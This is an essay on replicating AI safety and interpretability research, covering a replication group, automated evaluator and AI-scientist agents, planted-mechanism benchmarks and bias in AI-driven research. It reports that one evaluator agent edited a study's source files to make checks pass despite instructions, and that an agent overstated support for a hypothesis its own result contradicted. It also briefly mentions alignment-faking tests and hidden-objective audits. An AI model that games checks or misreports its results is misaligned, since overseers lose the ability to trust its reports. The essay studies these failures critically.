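Second Look Research began with a post on the forum LessWrong, in which Zephaniah Roe, then a student at the University of Chicago, complained that he and his colleagues were struggling to replicate several well-received AI safety papers. He described one as mostly false and said its good-looking statistics depended on a very specific way of evaluating the model. He thought a junior researcher could check a paper in 10 to 25 hours, and that about $200,000 a year would pay for a small team to check most of the important ones.

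Readers asked him to name the papers, and he declined. One replied that he learned nothing from a complaint without examples. As a point about evidence, this seems right, because nobody could check the accusation, but a student has obvious reasons not to denounce established researchers after a week's work. Another reader worried that replicators would confuse wrong papers with fragile ones, whose results are sound but depend on unwritten know-how. Someone else offered $250 for an honest attempt at replication and another $250 if the paper failed to replicate. The offer was well meant, but it would have paid twice as much for a refutation as for a confirmation.

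In *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, the group's founding document, Roe tried to guard against this. He compared looking for bad papers to looking for haunted houses, since anyone whose job is to find them will come back with a convincing story. He expected most replications to confirm the paper and turn up two very minor problems at most. The team would write its own code from the paper's description, then check the statistics, the baselines and any limitations visible only in the original code. If a replication failed, the team would contact the authors, publish their comments, and treat its own result as no more certain than the original.

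The document lists five considerations for choosing papers: how much a paper shapes debate, how much other research depends on it, how likely it is to fail, what a replication would cost, and how recent it is. Choosing papers that look likely to fail is a good way to catch mistakes, but their failure rate will be higher than the field's. The team could estimate the field's rate by also drawing a few papers at random each year.

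Some readers doubted that a replication team was needed. They argued that critics already examine results that become important, and that AI companies test methods before adopting them. Roe answered that outsiders never see the companies' tests, and that if critics wait until a result becomes important, other people can build on it before it is checked. When asked for an example, he named a Redwood Research paper on adversarial training, whose authors had admitted that parts of their first write-up were misleading. This example shows that misleading papers exist, but the authors corrected this one without a replication team.

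The first fellowship took place in summer 2026 at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory. *Summer AI safety opportunities at UChicago XLab* also advertised for a full-time cofounder. The fellows worked on AI safety in general, not just interpretability. The group confirmed the claims about overlapping features and found that the results of Google's earlier experiments on monitoring a model's written reasoning still held for newer models such as GPT-5.5.

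The group now plans to keep rerunning its experiments as companies release new models. A trusted undergraduate would run them overnight, and someone more experienced would read the results before publication. Each rerun would cost up to $5,000, with rare exceptions. If nothing had changed, the group would say so on its website, where it can publish results that nobody would turn into a paper. It planned to start in the autumn with one part-time undergraduate.

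Such work is also slower than it sounds. That summer, some code was incomplete or used different settings from the paper, and writing up a result sometimes took longer than the engineering. The list of replicated papers was still short at the end of the summer, so the estimate of 25 hours per paper may have been optimistic. A reader also noted that newer models may have seen the original paper in their training data. A famous test of whether models fake good behaviour reportedly makes newer models suspicious for this reason. Studies of circuits are probably less vulnerable, since training on a description of an attention head is unlikely to make a model develop that head.

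### Careful work for little credit

Miller, who led the recheck of the name circuit's faithfulness score, has explained why people seldom do this kind of work. Rerunning published code is usually straightforward, but rewriting the experiment exactly takes far longer and, he says, often brings little reward. He did it mainly because he was already building a software library that needed the code. Rewriting makes bugs and poor design choices much easier to notice, and in his experience many AI safety papers contain important ones that nobody finds.

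Quicker checks can be forgotten almost immediately. After a widely discussed 2025 experiment found that training a model on insecure code made it misbehave in unrelated ways, one researcher repeated it without any of the examples that contained a particular risky command. The model still misbehaved, which ruled out the simple explanation that those examples were the cause. The researcher mentioned the result in a Twitter comment and did little else to publicise it.

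*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls for safety claims to undergo adversarial replication by default, with outsiders trying hard to break each result. It also says the field should reward independent verification at least as highly as original discovery. Few employers do this now, and replicators need paid work as well as recognition.

Rival companies could also replicate findings, because they have the staff, the computing power and a reason to look for faults. Anthropic has released outside commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and others on one of its papers. One commentator, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open model. But competitors have no obligation to do this for future papers.

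### Having an AI agent rerun the experiments

If replication costs too much human time, AI agents could do some of it. In February 2026, *The Story is Not the Science* introduced MechEvalAgent, the automated system mentioned earlier in connection with checklists. It evaluates a piece of interpretability research in four steps:

1. Gather the research plan, the report, the code and the data, together with a walkthrough of how they fit together. For human-written work, the plan and claims come from the paper.
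2. Check coherence: does the code carry out the plan, and do the results support the conclusions?
3. Check reproducibility: does the code run, and does an agent that hasn't seen the report get the same results? Hiding the report stops the agent from copying its numbers. A separate agent then compares the two sets of results.
4. Check generalisability: does the finding hold for a new model, new examples or a related task?

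Each checklist item gets a pass or a fail. The system repeats the whole evaluation three times, and an item passes only if it passes every time.

MechEvalAgent's developers tested it on 30 research outputs. AI agents wrote 20 of them, ten replicating established papers and ten exploring open questions, and humans wrote the rest. Human evaluators using the same checklist found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of these and reported 51 more. It took under half an hour per AI-written output and about an hour per human-written one, while people took 2.2 hours on average. Its verdicts agreed with the human evaluators' over 80% of the time. Versions that couldn't run the code agreed only about 45% of the time, so evaluation is evidently much more reliable when it includes running a paper's experiments.

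Over 90% of the outputs had at least one reproducibility failure. This sounds like a crisis, but many of the failures were software errors such as missing packages or arrays of the wrong shape. One human-written notebook wouldn't open because its file was missing some closing brackets. The scoring is also strict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flawless study faces four checks and that each run has a 5% chance of wrongly failing any one of them. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one failure across three runs is

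$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 0.46$$

And because AI agents wrote two-thirds of the sample, the figure can't stand for the published literature.

Some failures were much more serious. One AI agent tried to replicate the study of the name circuit and found a circuit that retained −4.2% of the model's performance, which means it slightly preferred the wrong name on average. The agent's report nevertheless said that the results strongly supported the hypothesis. The developers suspect that such agents may be recalling published conclusions from their training data. In another project, the report claimed that the proposed circuit was important, although removing it did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components. A third report measured how well its circuit matched the model on only the first 20 examples, without mentioning this. Using all the examples raised the correlation from 0.66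 to 0.72.

The three people who evaluated MechEvalAgent also co-wrote its paper, and each output was examined by only one of them. They rated the quality of the system's verdicts above 4.7 out of 5. Because they had good reason to want the system to work, outside evaluators should repeat the test. In early runs, the system sometimes edited a study's source files so that a check would pass, despite instructions not to. The developers then restricted its access and monitored the files for changes.

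It also seems better at finding broken software than a mechanism that a paper missed. In some generalisability checks, it only tested whether early layers had a similar function in another model, which the human evaluators considered too weak. Even a thorough check on a new model wouldn't involve searching the original model for a second circuit.

### When a failed replication says little

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole research project. Its system draws on a database of 13,000 studies to propose a hypothesis, then runs experiments using a library of 32 methods. A verification agent checks that every reported result comes from a completed experiment. If the results support the hypothesis, it tests whether they hold when the method, data or model changes. The system revises doubtful findings, with advice from a separate AI reviewer, until they pass or the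 budget runs out.

The system tests each conclusion in several ways, which is more than many human teams do. But it stops when a result looks robust and continues when it doesn't, much like a researcher who reworks a messy result until it looks clean. If a wrong hypothesis had an independent 10% chance of passing each round, it would pass within five rounds 41% of the time. The system records its revisions, so its users could at least report how many rounds each finding took.

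Wang and colleagues tested the experimental skills of their system, Mechanist, by having it reproduce 16 existing papers. Human experts and a language model judged its work more reliable than that of Claude Code or an earlier AI-scientist system. However, a system that can repeat a published experiment may still misinterpret a new one.

One of Mechanist's own findings is about how the small model Pythia-1B handles prompts in which someone holds a false belief, such as that a football final is in Los Angeles when it is in New Jersey. Removing one attention head cut the model's accuracy on the person's belief from 0.86 to 0.34, while its accuracy on the real location stayed at 0.71. Removing three other heads cut accuracy on the real location from 0.78 to 0.21 and raised accuracy on the belief to 1.00. The paper calls these belief heads and presents a "mechanism theory" of belief.

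A simpler explanation also fits the four results. The first head might copy the city named in the prompt, and the other three might suppress that copying, without any of them representing anyone's beliefs. Researchers could test this with prompts that mention a wrong city but don't say that anyone believes it. Pythia's weights are public, so they wouldn't need permission.

Agents that specialise in replication have another weakness. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes one, Faraday, which replicated claims from a number of papers but failed on several whose results its developers trust. The developers therefore don't treat its failures as evidence against the original research.

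A simple calculation supports their caution. Suppose that 80 of 100 published claims are sound, and that an agent replicates 70% of the sound claims and 10% of the unsound ones. It will report 58 successes, of which 56 are sound, and 42 failures, of which 24 are also sound. A success would then be good evidence for a claim, but a failure would more likely result from an error by the agent than from an unsound claim. It would be sensible to use such an agent to decide which papers a person should look at next.

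### Where a check could be published

In a paper that appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, Lan and colleagues propose a permanent online platform where researchers would post replications, negative results, criticisms and unfinished experiments, and others could comment on them or continue them at any time. It would work like a more organised LessWrong, with features borrowed from the code-sharing site GitHub. Someone who ran out of time while looking for a backup circuit could post what they had for another person to finish.

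The platform would also record what each claim depends on. Suppose that a claim about where a model stores a name rests on three independent assumptions, each 90% likely to hold. If the claim needs all three, the chance that its foundations are sound is

$$0.9^3 \approx 0.73$$

If a later experiment undermined one of a claim's assumptions, the platform would lower its estimate for that claim and alert everyone following it. This would help readers who know a famous result but have missed the corrections. The percentages would still be people's guesses, however, and Lan and colleagues say humans should check them.

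The proposal is weaker on why anyone would contribute. Users would build public portfolios of their reviews and replications, which could serve as a résumé if employers came to value them. But good researchers have little reason to use the platform until employers value these portfolios, and that won't happen until good researchers use it. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform has no users yet. Funders could break this deadlock by paying for the first few dozen replications and asking grant applicants to list any they have done.

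The 2025 proposal for a "refutations and critiques" track would offer critics something researchers already want, a paper at a major machine learning conference. That would make spending months on a careful rebuttal less risky. But a track that accepts only refutations gives replicators a reason to hope the original paper fails, as the $500 bounty would have done. BlackboxNLP's 2026 track for reproducing established results seems better balanced, since it suits confirmations as well as failures. Conferences that want both could judge replications by how well they test the claim, regardless of the result.

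Reviewers of a registered report accept the plan before anyone knows the result, so their decision can't depend on it. The format would suit replications in interpretability better than first discoveries, because someone searching for an unknown circuit often can't say in advance which components or prompts will matter. Someone checking a published circuit could name the heads, write the new prompts, choose the type of ablation and set a pass mark, then have reviewers agree to all of it before the first run. The original authors could also object to the plan before they know whether the result will embarrass them.

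### Models with a known answer

Replication compares one team's findings with another's, so it can miss a mistake that both teams make. A benchmark with planted mechanisms instead compares findings with a known mechanism. Its designers build or train a model to use a particular circuit, then test whether a method finds it. InterpBench (2024) trains small networks similar to language models so that known components do the task and the rest have no effect on the output.

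Other researchers have planted a goal in a model instead of a circuit. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams to find out what it was. Later that year, a similar open model based on Llama 3.3 70B gave outsiders a chance to practise. Such exercises test whether auditors can discover a hidden objective, but the designers know only what behaviour they trained, not in detail which components produce it.

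Researchers could also use planted circuits to measure how often teams wrongly report a single mechanism. A designer might build 40 models, 20 with one circuit for a task and 20 with two circuits, either of which is enough to perform it. Research teams would study the models without knowing which were which. If they reported one mechanism in 12 of the 20 two-circuit models, the false single-mechanism rate would be 60%. A rate measured this way could replace the invented ones in the earlier examples.

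The same exercise could help separate the effects of incentives from those of methods. The designer could give all the teams the same tools, but pay half according to how accurate their account was and the other half according to how convincing reviewers found their paper. If both halves made equally many mistakes, the methods would be the more likely cause. If the second half more often reported a single mechanism in the models with two, the reward must have contributed. A short contest only weakly reproduces the incentives of a career, so finding no difference wouldn't rule them out.

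Planted models are also limited because a designer can plant only mechanisms that people already know how to describe, and ordinary training may produce stranger ones. A method that succeeds on planted circuits therefore still needs testing on real models, though one that fails on planted circuits probably deserves little trust on real ones.

### AI systems that inherit the bias

If AI agents take over more of this research, they will learn from a literature that may already favour clean results. Chauhan worries that they could amplify the bias in three stages. They may retrieve positive papers more readily than negative ones, summarise mixed evidence too confidently, and then use automated reviewers that prefer fluent and novel claims. The paper multiplies a factor for each stage:

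$$A = 1.4 \times 1.3 \times 1.2 \approx 2.18$$

These factors are assumptions, loosely based on studies of other systems. With more cautious values, Chauhan gets 1.52 or 1.33. But the model requires every factor to be at least 1, so it can't represent a system that corrects the literature's bias, such as an agent that looks for failed replications before forming a view. The calculation therefore illustrates how small biases can accumulate but isn't evidence that they do.

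In the earlier publication-filter example, 71% of the published papers were clean, although only 30% of the behaviours had a single mechanism. If an AI system gave each clean paper 2.18 times the weight of a mixed one, clean explanations would make up 84% of the evidence it used.

Chauhan cites fairly direct evidence for one of the stages, a 2025 study in which language models' summaries overgeneralised scientific claims in 26% to 73% of cases. A typical example would be a summary that turns "this circuit does most of the task on these prompts" into "this circuit does the task". The AI-written replication of the name circuit, with its confident conclusion and its −4.2% result, suggests that the danger extends to experiments.

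Chauhan also describes "confident rediscovery", in which a system proposes an idea that researchers have already discredited. An example from psychology is ego depletion, the theory that self-control runs down with use. An agent that retrieved only the early studies would find plenty of support and might recommend new experiments, even though a large replication in 2016 found little sign of the effect. In interpretability, an agent could make the same mistake with induction heads if it found the papers from 2022 but not the later ablations.

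To prevent this, Chauhan recommends databases of null results that AI systems can search, tests of whether a system detects retractions, and disclosure of the literature a system learned from. Interpretability would need somewhat different records, since its papers are more often incomplete than retracted. A useful entry might record that a circuit held up on the original prompts but failed on longer ones, and that it has a known backup. Lan and colleagues similarly warn that language models may not have had access to criticisms that researchers shared only informally.

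Mechanist shows why such records matter now. The system adds its validated discoveries to the database it draws later hypotheses from. If a neat but wrong explanation passes verification once, the system can build on it in the next round, long before outside researchers have tried to replicate it.
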